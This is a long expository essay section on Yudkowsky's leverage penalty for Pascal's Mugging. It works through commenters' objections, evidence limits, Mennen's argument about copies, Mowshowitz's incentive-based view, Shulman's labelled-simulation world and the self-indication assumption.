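This distinction came up when a commenter argued that the penalty would force us to reject established science. Archimedes's discovery of buoyancy affected billions of people by making later seafaring and naval battles possible. Under the penalty, the commenter suggested, Archimedes should have found it too important to believe. One reply was that a factor of 10<sup>10</sup> is insignificant compared with the evidence of seeing something float in a bathtub. Another was that many other people could have discovered the same law if he hadn't. On that view, Archimedes had great influence but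 little leverage, so the penalty was small to begin with.

However, limiting the claim to sole responsibility makes it less useful for decisions, which depend on the difference your choice will make, even if thousands of other people could make a similar difference. In a world built like the row of nodes, an ordinary choice might affect an enormous number of later lives, and the bound gives you no reason to doubt this. The limit is not a problem in the stranger's case, because he says that only you and he decide what happens.

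### From people to causal nodes

Yudkowsky counts causal nodes instead of people so that the penalty also covers offers that concern one person, like the one made to the television viewers. Another commenter's example shows more clearly which nodes have the leverage. A man says he has invented an immortality drug and a self-repairing spaceship, and has discovered that the universe will last at least another 3↑↑↑3 years. Unless you give him five dollars, he will give you the drug and leave you tied up on the ship for all that time.

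Even if you allow only one node per year, the voyage needs 3↑↑↑3 nodes, and each year would really need many more. The moments on board affect each other, but none of them can get you off the ship. Only the decisions before the launch determine whether the voyage takes place, so those few nodes have a leverage of at least 3↑↑↑3. Nodes from before the launch are a tiny fraction of the total, since almost every node in the story is part of the voyage.

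Counting nodes also helps when the payoff doesn't involve minds. Suppose someone offers 3↑↑↑↑3 paperclips to a machine that wants only paperclips. The machine can't argue that it was more likely to be one of the paperclips than the one who decides, because paperclips don't think. But paperclips are still parts of a causal graph, and the machine's decision would determine whether they exist. The commenter who raised this case disliked Hanson's original solution because it required you and the people you might save to be the same kind of thing, but agreed that the node version was probably general enough to cover paperclips.

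The node version of the argument is harder to picture, because you can imagine having been one of the people whose lives are at stake, but not having been a paperclip. Another commenter pointed out that most causal nodes aren't observers. Since the node version therefore can't rely on who you might have been, it has to assume that, before you have any evidence, you are no more likely to be at a node with great leverage than at any other. The proof doesn't establish this assumption, though it seems reasonable.

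A large payoff may not always need many nodes. A commenter asked about a single moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as an ordinary good experience. The reply was that your brain would need something like 3↑↑↑3 atoms to feel it, or at least that much computation in the background, so the penalty would still apply. The commenter then suggested dividing a hypothesis's prior by the number of bits your actions would flip, which seemed less arbitrary than counting people. All these measures assume that a small piece of the world can hold only a limited amount of value. That is plausible for anything like a human brain, but if it were false, the stranger could offer an enormous payoff involving very few nodes.

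### Treating yourself as a random node

The proof shows that nodes with great leverage are rare. To conclude that you are unlikely to be one, you also have to assume you are equally likely to be any node. Yudkowsky means this as a prior that you would assign "at the dawn of reasoning", before you know anything about where you are. One commenter was uneasy about this assumption and compared it to the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when you have no reason to favour any of them. The commenter thought it was a mistake to rely on such a rule because of its nice results, even though more sophisticated versions had often worked surprisingly well in finite cases.

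The counting argument penalizes bystanders who overhear the stranger's offer almost as much as it penalizes you. Another commenter asked whether bystanders could believe that you are about to save 3↑↑↑3 lives, since they have no leverage themselves. If they could, they would have an absurd reason not to help you, because anyone who got involved would reduce the chance of success by a factor of 3↑↑↑3. But in a world of 3↑↑↑3 people, hardly anyone stands next to a person who decides the fate of all the others, so a bystander's position is almost as rare as yours. One reader therefore suggested viewing the leverage penalty as a special case of a "locational penalty", which applies to any hypothesis that puts you in a rare place.

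A commenter who doubted that location was the right idea gave the example of a lottery. Catherine lives on a planet of 3↑↑↑3 people and has won the planet-wide lottery. Someone dressed as a lottery official asks for her identity card. That day, one person in every 3↑↑3 has dressed up as an official, as a prank, to run off with people's cards. The proportion is tiny, but pranksters still vastly outnumber real officials, so Catherine and everyone standing near her should assume she is talking to a prankster. In the commenter's view, the penalty is the ratio of real officials to pranksters. This gives Catherine and the crowd the same answer without assigning either a special probability.

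### Humanity's place in the universe

Yudkowsky also applies the penalty to a case in which the leverage might be real. He estimates that the galaxies humanity could reach contain about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, which our descendants might turn into the equivalent of about 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life if things go well. This is a rough figure that ignores many details of energy and computing. About 10<sup>11</sup> people have lived on Earth, each for about a century at most. If our survival determines whether that future happens, then what people do in about 10<sup>11</sup> centuries of life determines whether 10<sup>80</sup> more are lived.

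He puts the prior probability of being in such a position at around 10<sup>−68</sup>. You can get this figure from the bound by allowing 10<sup>11</sup> deciders on each of 10 occasions, which makes k equal to 10<sup>12</sup>:

k/X = 10<sup>12</sup>/10<sup>80</sup> = 10<sup>−68</sup>

To raise a prior of 10<sup>−68</sup> to even odds, you need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10<sup>68</sup>, or 226 bits. Yudkowsky considers this achievable because your eyes send your brain about a megabit per second, which is 226 bits in less than a thousandth of a second. The data also has to be distinctive, and he argues that it is. If only 10<sup>11</sup> out of 10<sup>80</sup> life-centuries belong to creatures with organic bodies, then looking around your room gives you experiences that almost nobody else in the history of the universe will have. That should quickly convince you that you are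 one of the early humans, but no experience could be distinctive enough to overcome a prior of 1/3↑↑↑3.

Once you accept that you are an early human, you need much less further evidence to believe that you are an unusually important one. Yudkowsky imagines that 10,000 people make a major contribution to a project that saves humanity's future. They would be one in 10 million of the people who have ever lived, which adds only about 23 bits to the 226. He argues that most clever reasons for doubting that you could be one of them would also be reasons for doubting that you live on Earth.

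Simulations might reduce your leverage without eliminating it. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that an experience like yours occurs in 10<sup>20</sup> simulations of the past for every time it occurs in reality. Without simulations, each early life-century would have an average share of 10<sup>69</sup> future life-centuries, and dividing by 10<sup>20</sup> leaves 10<sup>49</sup>. He doesn't think the penalty forces you to believe in such simulations when the stakes are as small as 10<sup>80</sup>.

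This argument assumes the enormous future. If humanity died out soon and nobody else ever lived, your room would look the same. Everyone in that small world would be an early human, whereas in the large one only one life-century in 10<sup>69</sup> would belong to an early human. If you treat yourself as a random pick from all the life-centuries in your world, your experience favours the small world by a factor of 10<sup>69</sup>. You can tell from the room that you are an early human, but not that early humans have so much leverage. A commenter used the same reasoning against the man with the spaceship, arguing that if there really were 3↑↑↑3 years of life ahead, you would be very unlikely to find yourself at the start of them. Yudkowsky ended the post worried that his proposal might imply "anything crazy on anthropic problems", which concern what you can infer from your own existence and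 position.

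## What evidence does to a penalised hypothesis

A prior low enough to cancel out 3↑↑↑3 lives may be too low for any evidence to overcome. Yudkowsky named *Pascal's Muggle* after this problem. In the Harry Potter novels, a Muggle is an ordinary person who fails to notice magic, and an agent with a leverage penalty may similarly have to reject a hypothesis despite strong evidence for it.

### A hole in the sky

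In the post's first dialogue, the stranger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. You refuse because you put your chance of having such an effect at about one in a googolplex. His clothes then turn into robes with tiny galaxies inside them, and a burning gap opens above the alley. You hear people screaming in the next street, so others can see it too. You can now believe that he is a Matrix Lord, but you still refuse, because you would need something like a googol bits of evidence to believe that he will save a googolplex people if you pay. He vanishes, taking with him the button that would have saved them.

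A few days later, at the physics institute where you work, a colleague shows you a theory that predicts a googolplex descendants. Her simple equations explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data, but they also imply that our descendants could use dark energy for the computing that so many people would need. Humanity could prevent this by destroying itself first, so people alive today would have a leverage of about a googolplex. You tell her the equations must be wrong. This case is more troubling than the alley one because nobody is asking for money and the evidence is ordinary science.

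You could instead accept the equations but deny that the people will ever exist. The penalty makes it nearly impossible that a googolplex people will exist and you live early enough to affect whether they do, and the telescope observations are evidence about dark energy, not about how many descendants we will have. But this is hardly less dogmatic than rejecting the equations, because you would have to be almost certain that something will stop humanity from using dark energy, however well the engineering seemed to be going.

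### How much a lifetime of evidence can prove

Yudkowsky estimates the strongest evidence that could reach a human brain in a century. He assumes that your senses deliver a megabit per second and that each bit has at least a one in 10<sup>12</sup> chance of being wrong. Even if a hypothesis predicts a 1 with certainty and its rivals all predict a 0, an error will turn the 0 into a 1 at least once in every 10<sup>12</sup> times, so a single bit can't have a likelihood ratio much above 10<sup>12</sup>.

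A century is about 3.16 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 3.16 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits at a million bits per second. If every bit multiplies the odds by 10<sup>12</sup>, the combined likelihood ratio is a 1 followed by about 38 quadrillion zeros. The ceiling in *Pascal's Muggle* is a 1 followed by 10<sup>26</sup> zeros, which Yudkowsky describes as "the absurdly most". His assumptions don't require a ceiling that high, but the difference hardly matters here, because a googolplex has 10<sup>100</sup> zeros. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would take about 2.6 × 10<sup>83</sup> century-long lifetimes of perfect evidence.

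The true limit is probably much lower, because one error can affect many bits at once. If there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that you would hallucinate the whole scene, then the scene can't have a likelihood ratio much above a trillion, however many bits it contains. Yudkowsky also mentions Boltzmann brains, which are minds with false experiences that form from random movements of matter. He expects such minds to outnumber people who really have enormous leverage, at least in finite graphs.

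One commenter on the post pointed out that a bit of sensory data is not the same as a bit of evidence. You could consistently give the next bit a 1 in 3↑↑↑3 chance of being a zero, and a single zero might then convince you of the stranger's story. Another commenter replied that this would mean trusting your senses far more than you have any reason to. A probability that small would be a poor estimate of how often eyes and brains go wrong.

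### Paying without believing

Yudkowsky then noticed that you don't have to believe the stranger to act on the evidence. In a second dialogue, you start with a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 that he will save 3↑↑↑3 lives. The sky opens. That morning you would have given such a sight less than a one-in-a-billion chance, so you multiply the probability by at least a billion:

(10<sup>9</sup>/3↑↑↑3) × 3↑↑↑3 lives = 10<sup>9</sup> lives

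You tell the stranger that he is almost certainly lying and hand him the five dollars. The number of lives cancels out, so your behaviour depends on how good the evidence is, not on how large a number he names. An offer of 3↑↑↑4 lives with the same evidence would also be worth a billion.

Yudkowsky gives only this example, but it follows from a general rule with a short derivation. Suppose your expected leverage before you see any evidence is at most k, as the counting argument implies for finite graphs. Let P(E) be the probability you assigned beforehand to seeing the evidence E.

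1. Your expected leverage is an average over two cases: you see E, or you don't. The first case contributes P(E) multiplied by your expected leverage given E.
2. Leverage is never negative, so this contribution can't be greater than the whole, which is at most k.
3. Dividing by P(E) shows that your expected leverage after seeing E is at most k/P(E).

If k is 100 and P(E) is one in a billion, your expected leverage after the sky opens is at most 100 billion lives, whatever the stranger promises. This means you can't give even odds to a leverage above 200 billion, because that alone would push the average over 100 billion. So you will still think the stranger is lying about 3↑↑↑3 lives, although a smaller claim might persuade you.

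The bound is always true, but sometimes it is too loose to be useful. Any exact sequence of 20 coin flips has a probability of about one in a million, so k/P(E) is about 100 million, yet you learn nothing about your leverage from the flips. You can tighten the bound by replacing 1/P(E) with the largest factor by which the evidence raises the probability of any position you might occupy. For the coins this factor is 1, so the bound stays at k.

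Humanity's possible future passes the test. Given that future, only 10<sup>11</sup> out of 10<sup>80</sup> life-centuries belong to early humans, so P(E) for an early human's experience is 10<sup>−69</sup>. The earlier calculation used a k of 10<sup>12</sup>, which makes the limit 10<sup>81</sup>, just enough for a leverage of 10<sup>80</sup>. The penalty is therefore not "an inescapable commandment of modesty" (*Pascal's Muggle*), because you can believe that you have great leverage if your experiences are correspondingly rare.

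### Why the prior needs both penalties

The bound depends on k, and k depends on the probabilities of all possible worlds adding up to one. A leverage penalty alone doesn't guarantee that they do. If you assign a probability of 1/X to deciding the fate of exactly X people, for every X from 2 upwards, the first three probabilities add up to more than one, and the expected value is again the infinite sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ….

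A somewhat harsher penalty doesn't fix this. Probabilities proportional to 1/X<sup>2</sup> can sum to one, but X lives multiplied by 1/X<sup>2</sup> is 1/X, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … still grows without limit.

Yudkowsky's solution is to apply the two penalties to different things. The complexity penalty sets the probability of each world, and the leverage penalty divides that probability among the world's nodes. Suppose one possible world has 10 nodes and a probability of 1/2, another has a googol nodes and a probability of 1/4, and a third has 3↑↑↑3 nodes and a probability of 1/8. In each world, one node decides the fate of all the others. Your chance of being that node in the third world is 1/8 divided by 3↑↑↑3. Multiplying this chance by that node's leverage gives almost exactly 1/8. However large the worlds are, their contributions shrink along with their probabilities, so the total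 is never more than k.

The leverage penalty fully resolves the divergence in expected value for a single agent in a finite graph. Yudkowsky considered it the best prior he could find, though he called the problem "wide-open". He wondered whether any real state of affairs could match such a prior, and suggested a collection of universes, each with a fixed amount of reality divided among its nodes.

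The complexity penalty also reduces the number of lives you can expect to save by paying after you see the hole in the sky. The dialogue's figure of a billion lives omits this penalty. If describing the stranger's world and his offer takes 50 bits, you have to multiply the billion by 2<sup>−50</sup>, which leaves less than a millionth of a life. The evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 10<sup>15</sup>, rather than 10<sup>9</sup>, before you could expect to save one life by paying.

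A commenter found it odd that combining the penalties might make you more willing to pay for 10 to the power of 10<sup>100</sup> lives than for 10 to the power of 10<sup>101</sup>. The leverage penalty makes the two offers equal, and the larger number may take more bits to describe. Another commenter didn't find this strange, since you might lend a man ten dollars if he promised to pay back twenty tomorrow but would be less tempted if he promised a million. The comparison is only partly right, because the million makes you suspicious by its size, while under the combined penalty only the length of the description matters. A stranger offering to save lives therefore does best by promising a huge number that is easy to state.

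### Whether you choose for yourself or for every copy of you

The combined prior limits how many people you should expect to affect, but not how many you should expect to exist. If the probability of a population of N is proportional to 1/N<sup>2</sup>, the expected population is infinite, because the sum of N × 1/N<sup>2</sup> diverges. When a commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* pointed out how fast the prior would have to fall to keep the expected population finite, someone replied that it didn't need to be finite. To compare two actions, you only need the expected number of people you affect to be finite.

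That holds if you choose only for yourself. But a large enough world might contain many copies of you, who all reason as you do and so make the same choice. In a December 2017 post, LessWrong contributor Alex Mennen therefore asked which policy would be best for all the copies if it were chosen before any of them knew its location.

Suppose there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of you, and a real Matrix Lord will approach one of them and kill all the others if that one refuses to pay. Any given copy is unlikely to be the one he approaches, but a policy of paying would save almost everyone in that world. This benefit doesn't depend on your being the copy he chooses, so there is no reason to divide that world's probability by 3↑↑↑3.

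Defenders of the penalty replied that a world with just as many copies and no Matrix Lords is much more likely. If impostors approach one copy in every 10<sup>10</sup>, a policy of paying costs an enormous number of copies five dollars each, and this outweighs the lives saved in the less likely world. In a follow-up post, Mennen agreed that this was a good point, but then considered a world of (3↑↑↑3)<sup>2</sup> copies, where 3↑↑↑3 of them might meet real Matrix Lords, each with power over 3↑↑↑3 others. That world favours paying, but an equally large world full of impostors favours refusing, and cubing the population favours paying again. Mennen compares the result to 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which seems to equal 0 or 1 depending on how you group the terms, but has no sum. Mennen thinks the underlying problem is that the argument for the leverage prior gives no reason for the expected population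 to be finite.

The counting argument shows how both sides can be right. In a world of N nodes, the leverages sum to at most kN, so a random node's expected leverage is at most k, however large N is. But a policy that every node follows can affect up to kN fates, so its expected effect can be as large as k times the expected population. This limit disappears if the expected population is infinite. A finite expected difference is enough to choose between two actions, and the leverage prior provides one if you choose only for yourself, but not if you choose for everyone who reasons as you do.

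Another commenter on the 2013 post had suggested that you might not need a finite difference, as long as you know whether it is positive or negative. That doesn't help with Mennen's series, because the sign changes each time you consider a larger world.

Mennen uses a bet to argue that a person who adds up lives should choose as if for all their copies. Suppose the world is equally likely to contain one person or two, and each person can bet that there are two. If the bet wins, two people collect, but if it loses, only one person pays. Someone who cares about total winnings should therefore bet as if the two-person world were twice as likely as the one-person world. This matches the self-indication assumption, which weights worlds by how many observers they contain. The leverage penalty instead fits the self-sampling assumption, which treats you as a random observer within your world and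 leaves the two worlds equally likely.

If the expected population is infinite, the self-indication assumption gives no definite probabilities. Mennen takes the lack of convergence as a reason to stop valuing lives in strict proportion to their number. An agent can still use the leverage prior consistently, but only by ignoring its copies' gains and losses, which is awkward for someone who wants to count every life equally.

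### Revising the prior

Yudkowsky found his own fix "overly clever" and was uneasy about an agent that pays while claiming a probability of about 10<sup>9</sup>/3↑↑↑3 that the money will do any good. If the sky really opened, he thinks he would say "You turned into a cat", a private joke about seeing the impossible. He would then hand over the five dollars, offer another twenty for some further requests, and listen carefully to why his prior had been wrong.

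If you start with a probability of 10<sup>−100</sup> and see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10<sup>10</sup>, Bayes's theorem raises it only to 10<sup>−90</sup>. Yudkowsky thinks you should instead suspect that the evidence is weaker than it looks, or that 10<sup>−100</sup> was a mistake, because an agent with sensible priors should hardly ever see such strong evidence for something it considered so improbable. One commenter objected that an evening of rolling dice routinely produces a sequence that was just as unlikely beforehand. Yudkowsky replied that he meant possibilities distinctive enough for someone to write down in advance, and nobody does that with the sequence the dice happen to produce.

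The stranger in the dialogue points out that if you would take him seriously after seeing the hole, and no evidence can have a likelihood ratio above a certain ceiling, then your probability can't be as low as 1/3↑↑↑3 now. With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even the lowest prior that evidence could overcome would justify paying him five dollars.

Yudkowsky admits that his position is inconsistent, but says that an agent with limited computing power can't avoid some inconsistency. Suppose someone asks you how likely a theorem is, and you say 50 per cent. They then show you a lemma, a smaller result that seems obviously true and implies the theorem. You now give the lemma and the theorem together a probability of 90 per cent. The theorem alone can't be less likely than both together, so your first answer was too low, but you couldn't have known that before you saw the lemma. He says he would likewise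 revise his prior about Matrix Lords if he saw the evidence, but not because someone asked him to imagine it.

Mennen thinks the comparison works against Yudkowsky, because you change your mind about a lemma's consequences as soon as you think of the lemma. If you decide that seeing a hole in the sky would raise your probability for the stranger's story to 1 in 1,000, and you put the chance of seeing such a hole at 10<sup>−12</sup>, then your probability for the story must already be at least 10<sup>−15</sup>. You have now done this calculation, so limited computing power no longer excuses a lower probability. At 10<sup>−15</sup>, you would give the stranger five dollars without seeing a miracle. This is a serious problem for the proposal to revise the prior, which avoids the Muggle's stubbornness only by giving up the tiny probability that kept you from paying in the alley.

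Mennen also doubts that anyone assigns the story such a tiny probability. After opening the sky, the stranger might add that if his story is true, then so is some other unlikely claim that you can later bet on with a third party. Many people would see this as a useful tip and take the bet at good enough odds. Someone who still gave the story a probability of 10<sup>9</sup>/3↑↑↑3 would ignore the tip. This suggests that the leverage prior isn't what makes most people refuse the stranger, though it doesn't show that the prior is irrational.

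### What the stranger could gain by lying

Two days after Mennen's first post appeared, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz offered a different reason to refuse the stranger in the alley at first but pay him once the sky opens. Mowshowitz calls the leverage penalty a crude hack. He thinks the probability that the stranger is a Matrix Lord is far higher than five in a googolplex, but he still refuses at first because he is choosing a policy that other people can respond to. Muggers use guns because people hand over their wallets at gunpoint, and they would use bananas if that worked too. Likewise, paying anyone who names a large enough number gives people a reason to name large numbers.

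A stranger who can tear a hole in the sky has little to gain by lying for five dollars, because opening the hole must cost more than that and he would have easier ways to get money. So a policy of paying people who open the sky doesn't attract ordinary con artists. Mowshowitz keeps two parts of the leverage penalty. He wouldn't reward someone just for saying a larger number, and he would treat claims of great leverage with suspicion because most of them are false.

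This is a convincing account of why sensible people behave as they do, and it doesn't require them to believe anything to a precision of 1/3↑↑↑3. But one commenter objected that it fails for an agent who counts every life equally, because the harm from encouraging con artists is limited to our world and even a tiny chance of saving a googolplex people outweighs it. Another pointed out that such an agent would keep paying one false Matrix Lord after another, and look desperately for more when its money ran out.

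Mowshowitz answered that his policy also affects agents who reason like him in other worlds, including the Matrix Lords' own, where the stakes could be just as large. This requires comparing two enormous stakes, and Mennen's series shows how hard it is to say which should count for more. He added that, before he meets the stranger, he really does think the probability of anyone making a genuine offer of this kind without evidence is low enough to ignore. But someone who values a googolplex lives a googolplex times as much as one can ignore that possibility only if its probability is about as low as the leverage penalty would make it.

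## Finite worlds that seem to escape the penalty

The double count holds in any finite graph where at most k nodes settle each fate. But readers of *Pascal's Muggle* proposed finite worlds where far more than k nodes bear on each fate, where a single node holds enormous value, or where you can tell at once that you aren't one of the many whose fates are at stake. The penalty still works in some of these worlds, though usually with drawbacks.

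### A speck of dust in every run

One commenter imagined a Matrix Lord who runs simulations of human civilisation one after another and approaches a few carefully chosen people in each. He offers to keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex runs in exchange for five dollars. Almost everyone refuses, so people keep getting dust in their eyes. The commenter estimated that perhaps one node in a billion in such a world could affect an enormous number of others, which is much too common for a penalty on rare positions to matter.

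Whether that is right depends on how many people could have stopped the same speck. Suppose the Lord makes one offer in each run, and each offer covers the next 1,000 runs instead of the next googolplex.

If every offer concerns its own specks, a typical run contains 1,000 specks, one for each of the last 1,000 offers. That makes 1,000 specks for every offer, so at most one node in 1,001 can have a leverage of 1,000, as the bound requires. If the number is a googolplex instead of 1,000, every run must hold a googolplex specks, so it must be far larger than a civilisation of ten billion people. Your chance of being the person with the offer is then about one in a googolplex, not one in a billion, and the penalty works as usual.

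But perhaps each run has only one speck, and any of the last 1,000 people could have stopped it by paying. The runs can then be small and the offers common. Since 1,000 people's decisions can affect each speck, k is also 1,000. The bound k/X is then 1, which rules nothing out, so the penalty disappears.

The effect of your payment now depends on whether others pay. If nobody else pays, your five dollars spare 1,000 people a speck. If one person in 100 pays, the chance that none of the other 999 people stopped a given speck is about 1 in 23,000, so your payment spares about 0.04 specks on average. In the original story, even one payer in a trillion would make your payment worthless. The offer is valuable only if payers are about as rare as one in a googolplex, which is a much stronger condition than almost everyone refusing.

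But a population that always refuses on principle would meet the condition. Each member could have spared a googolplex people for five dollars, and a complexity penalty alone is too small to offset a googolplex. They would do better to pay at random. With 1,000 runs and one payer in 100, they would stop 99.996 per cent of the specks at an average cost of about five cents per member. So a well-informed stranger should say that a googolplex people had the same chance before you and all turned him down, instead of claiming that you alone decide.

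### Beings who can see that they are simulated

The researcher Carl Shulman described a world too small to contain huge numbers of Boltzmann brains, so chance doesn't produce many minds with your experiences. People in it can build hypercomputers, machines far more powerful than any ordinary computer, and use them to simulate as many happy lives as they like. The simulated lives are as real and valuable as anyone else's. Everyone in the simulations sees a floating label identifying their world as a simulation, so nobody could confuse the many people inside with the few outside.

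Shulman thought this combination very improbable, given what we know about physics, but nowhere near as improbable as 1/3↑↑↑3. He found it unreasonable to assign such a world an infinitesimal probability and then jump to a sizeable one on learning that hypercomputers are possible.

Yudkowsky replied on *Pascal’s Muggle* that the world as a whole is very unlikely, but only as unlikely as its complexity implies. Being one of the people in it without a label is infinitesimally unlikely, but looking around and seeing no label gives you a likelihood ratio large enough to cancel that improbability. Ordinary evidence can't cancel an improbability on the scale of 3↑↑↑3, because eyes and brains make mistakes. But Shulman's description specifies that the labels never fail, which takes only a few words to add.

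Shulman answered that, in that case, almost any action has an enormous expected payoff. Suppose the world has a prior of 10<sup>−30</sup> and contains 10<sup>11</sup> people without labels and 3↑↑↑3 beings with them. Each unlabelled person has an average share of 3↑↑↑3/10<sup>11</sup> in the fate of the labelled beings. If you still give this world a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup> after seeing that you have no label, your expected leverage is 3↑↑↑3/10<sup>41</sup>, which is still enormous because dividing by 10<sup>41</sup> removes only about 41 digits.

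Yudkowsky conceded that this "does sound like a problem". He hadn't considered that a short list of axioms could make the likelihood ratio for your exact situation as large as you like. He felt that this ought to violate Hanson's principle, but he couldn't say how. He also suggested that the missing label might be evidence against the whole world, since people without labels are a tiny fraction of it.

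That suggestion repairs the penalty. In Shulman's world, the chance of seeing no label is about 10<sup>11</sup>/3↑↑↑3, while in an ordinary world it is 1. Seeing no label reduces the probability of Shulman's world from 10<sup>−30</sup> to about 10<sup>−30</sup> × 10<sup>11</sup>/3↑↑↑3. Multiplying by your share of the leverage gives 10<sup>−30</sup> lives, which is negligible. The general limit on expected leverage, k/P(E), leads to the same conclusion. You fully expected to see no label, so P(E) is close to 1 and the evidence can't raise your expected leverage much above k.

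But as Yudkowsky noticed, the repair brings in the Doomsday argument, which treats your early place in history as evidence that history will be short, just as seeing your room favoured a small world over one with 10<sup>80</sup> life-centuries. Many people find it hard to believe that you can learn this without examining any threats to humanity. Another commenter pointed out that a prior that treats you as a random node also favours worlds where a large share of the nodes have experiences like yours. These include worlds full of civilisations that never leave their home planets, because civilisations that spread would fill the nodes with something else.

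The repair doesn't answer Shulman's original complaint either. If engineers built a working hypercomputer tomorrow, you would have to be almost certain, as with dark energy, that nobody would ever use it to run enough lives.

Shulman was surprised that the problem was new to Yudkowsky, because people had raised versions of it from the start. In 2007, Michael Vassar suggested that instead of threatening 3↑↑↑↑3 humans, the mugger could threaten to create a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs, which would be worse if suffering adds up. Yudkowsky replied that this made his brain explode.

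The pigs raise the same difficulty as the paperclips, since neither can consider an offer from a Matrix Lord. Whether the penalty covers them depends on your reference class, the set of things you regard yourself as a random member of. If it contains only beings who could think about the offer, the number of pigs counts without a penalty. If it contains every causal node, the penalty applies, but you have to reason as though you might have been a moment in the life of a pig.

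One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* tried to think of someone with great causal importance whose position wasn't also improbable, and found it surprisingly hard. Another explained that on Yudkowsky's assumptions no such person can exist. If you matter far more than the rest of your reference class, few members of the class are like you, and that rarity is the evidence against your being in that position. This is a good defence as long as the reference class includes everything of value, but the examples of the pigs and the labelled beings cast doubt on that.

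### One enormously intense moment

The double count limits how many nodes you can expect to affect. To turn this into a limit on value, you also need a limit on how much value each node can hold. If no node holds more than v units, you can expect to settle at most kv units. If k is 100 and each node holds at most one life-century, the limit is 100 life-centuries.

A moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as normal might need only a few nodes. The graph could have just three: your decision, the button press and the moment of pleasure. You have a one-in-three chance of being the decision, and no leverage penalty reduces that chance by much. If describing this world takes 100 bits, its probability is about 10<sup>−30</sup>, and the expected value of paying is still about a third of 3↑↑↑3/10<sup>30</sup> ordinary moments of pleasure.

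One reply is that a brain would need something like 3↑↑↑3 atoms to feel so much. This assumes that intensity adds up across the parts of a brain. If intensity instead works like a number in a computer's memory, the number of nodes needed grows only with the number of digits. A moment a googolplex times as intense as normal would take about a googol digits, and dividing its prior by a few googols hardly matters when the payoff is a googolplex. The same objection applies to the proposal to divide a prior by the number of bits your actions would flip.

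Pleasure probably doesn't work this way. Writing a larger number in a part of memory marked "pleasure" doesn't obviously make anyone happier. A human brain also has too few possible states to distinguish a googolplex levels of pleasure. One commenter put the brain at about 10<sup>10</sup> neurons, and if each were simply on or off, the number of possible states would have about three billion digits, whereas a googolplex has a googol digits. Another commenter thought that creating so much human value would require either an enormous number of humans or one human whose life was that many times better without being longer, which seemed impossible.

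So the penalty handles the intense moment if you are certain that small things can't hold unlimited value. If you give even a small fixed probability to the view that they can, the penalty no longer cancels the stranger's promised payoff.

### Weighting worlds by how many people share your evidence

The self-indication assumption, which Mennen's bet supported, multiplies the probability of each world by the number of observers in it who have your evidence. This removes the Doomsday argument, because a long history gains exactly as much probability from having more people as it loses from your being early in it.

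In *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) treats the debate over the assumption as one of three topics that could upset the simplest case for strong longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is the key moral priority of our time. The assumption can also undo the leverage penalty, depending on what the other people in the large world experience.

Suppose you are almost certain that you live in a small world where nobody has any leverage and only you have your evidence. You give a prior of 10<sup>−30</sup> to a large world where one person with your evidence decides the fate of N = 3↑↑↑3 others. The table gives the number of lives you can expect to save by paying.

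| What the N others experience | With the leverage penalty | With the self-indication assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Something plainly different, such as a label | 10<sup>−30</sup> | N/10<sup>30</sup> |
| The same offer, but a false one | 10<sup>−30</sup> | about 1 |

When the others have labels, only one person in the large world has your evidence, so the self-indication assumption multiplies that world's probability by 1, with no reduction for the N people you turned out not to be. The leverage penalty therefore disappears, and multiplying N lives by a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup> gives an absurdly large expected number of lives.

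When the others all hear false offers, the assumption multiplies the large world's probability by about N. You become practically certain that you live there, but also that you are one of the N people with a false offer. Your chance of having the real one is about 1/N, which again cancels the number of lives and leaves about one expected life saved for five dollars, which would still be a bargain. But the assumption also multiplies the probability of an equally large world in which every offer is false by about N. If that world is a billion times as likely to begin with, you can expect to save only about a billionth of a life.

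This is awkward for the penalty because, as Shulman pointed out on *Pascal's Muggle*, Hanson accepts the self-indication assumption. A world with 3↑↑↑3 copies of Hanson would become 3↑↑↑3 times as likely, while a world with only one copy, who could affect 3↑↑↑↑3 creatures with different experiences, would get no boost. This doesn't make the single copy's world too unlikely to matter, because 3↑↑↑3 copies are far too few to outweigh 3↑↑↑↑3 creatures. You can imagine a world with more copies, and then another with still higher stakes, and the comparison never settles, as in Mennen's series.

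### A one-in-ten-billion doubt

The self-indication assumption causes trouble even if you only think it might be right. Shulman asked a general question about any argument that delivers near-infinite certainty if its assumptions hold: "now do I have nigh-infinite certainty in the assumptions?"

Suppose there is a one in 10<sup>10</sup> chance that the leverage penalty rests on a mistake, and that without it the stranger's story would have a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup>. This possibility alone contributes

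10<sup>−10</sup> × 10<sup>−30</sup> × 3↑↑↑3 lives = 3↑↑↑3/10<sup>40</sup> lives

to the expected value of paying. If the penalty is correct, paying saves less than one life on average, so the small doubt determines the whole answer. Being more confident doesn't help much. With a doubt of one in a googol, you divide by 10<sup>130</sup> instead of 10<sup>40</sup>. To make the result less than one life, your doubt would have to be below 10<sup>30</sup>/3↑↑↑3.

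The mugger in *Pascal's Muggle* makes a similar point. He asks Yudkowsky if he could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong only about once. Yudkowsky admits that he couldn't, but says this is no reason to raise the probability of any claim someone happens to make, because his probabilities would then add up to more than one. Yudkowsky is right that you can't do this for every claim, since at most 10<sup>40</sup> mutually exclusive stories can each have a probability of 10<sup>−40</sup> or more. But the stranger needs only one particular doubt about one particular rule, and that doubt can have such a probability without exceeding the limit.

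A commenter argued that if a lifetime of evidence can't overcome a prior of 1/3↑↑↑3, it can't justify assigning one either, because everything you know about physics and causes came through the same senses. Overcoming a prior and assigning one aren't quite comparable, because you don't need N-to-1 evidence to assign a probability of 1/N. In a lottery with N tickets, you can give yourself a 1/N chance of winning simply because you have no reason to favour any ticket. Even if you suspect that the draw is rigged, your chance is still 1/N if you have no idea who it favours.

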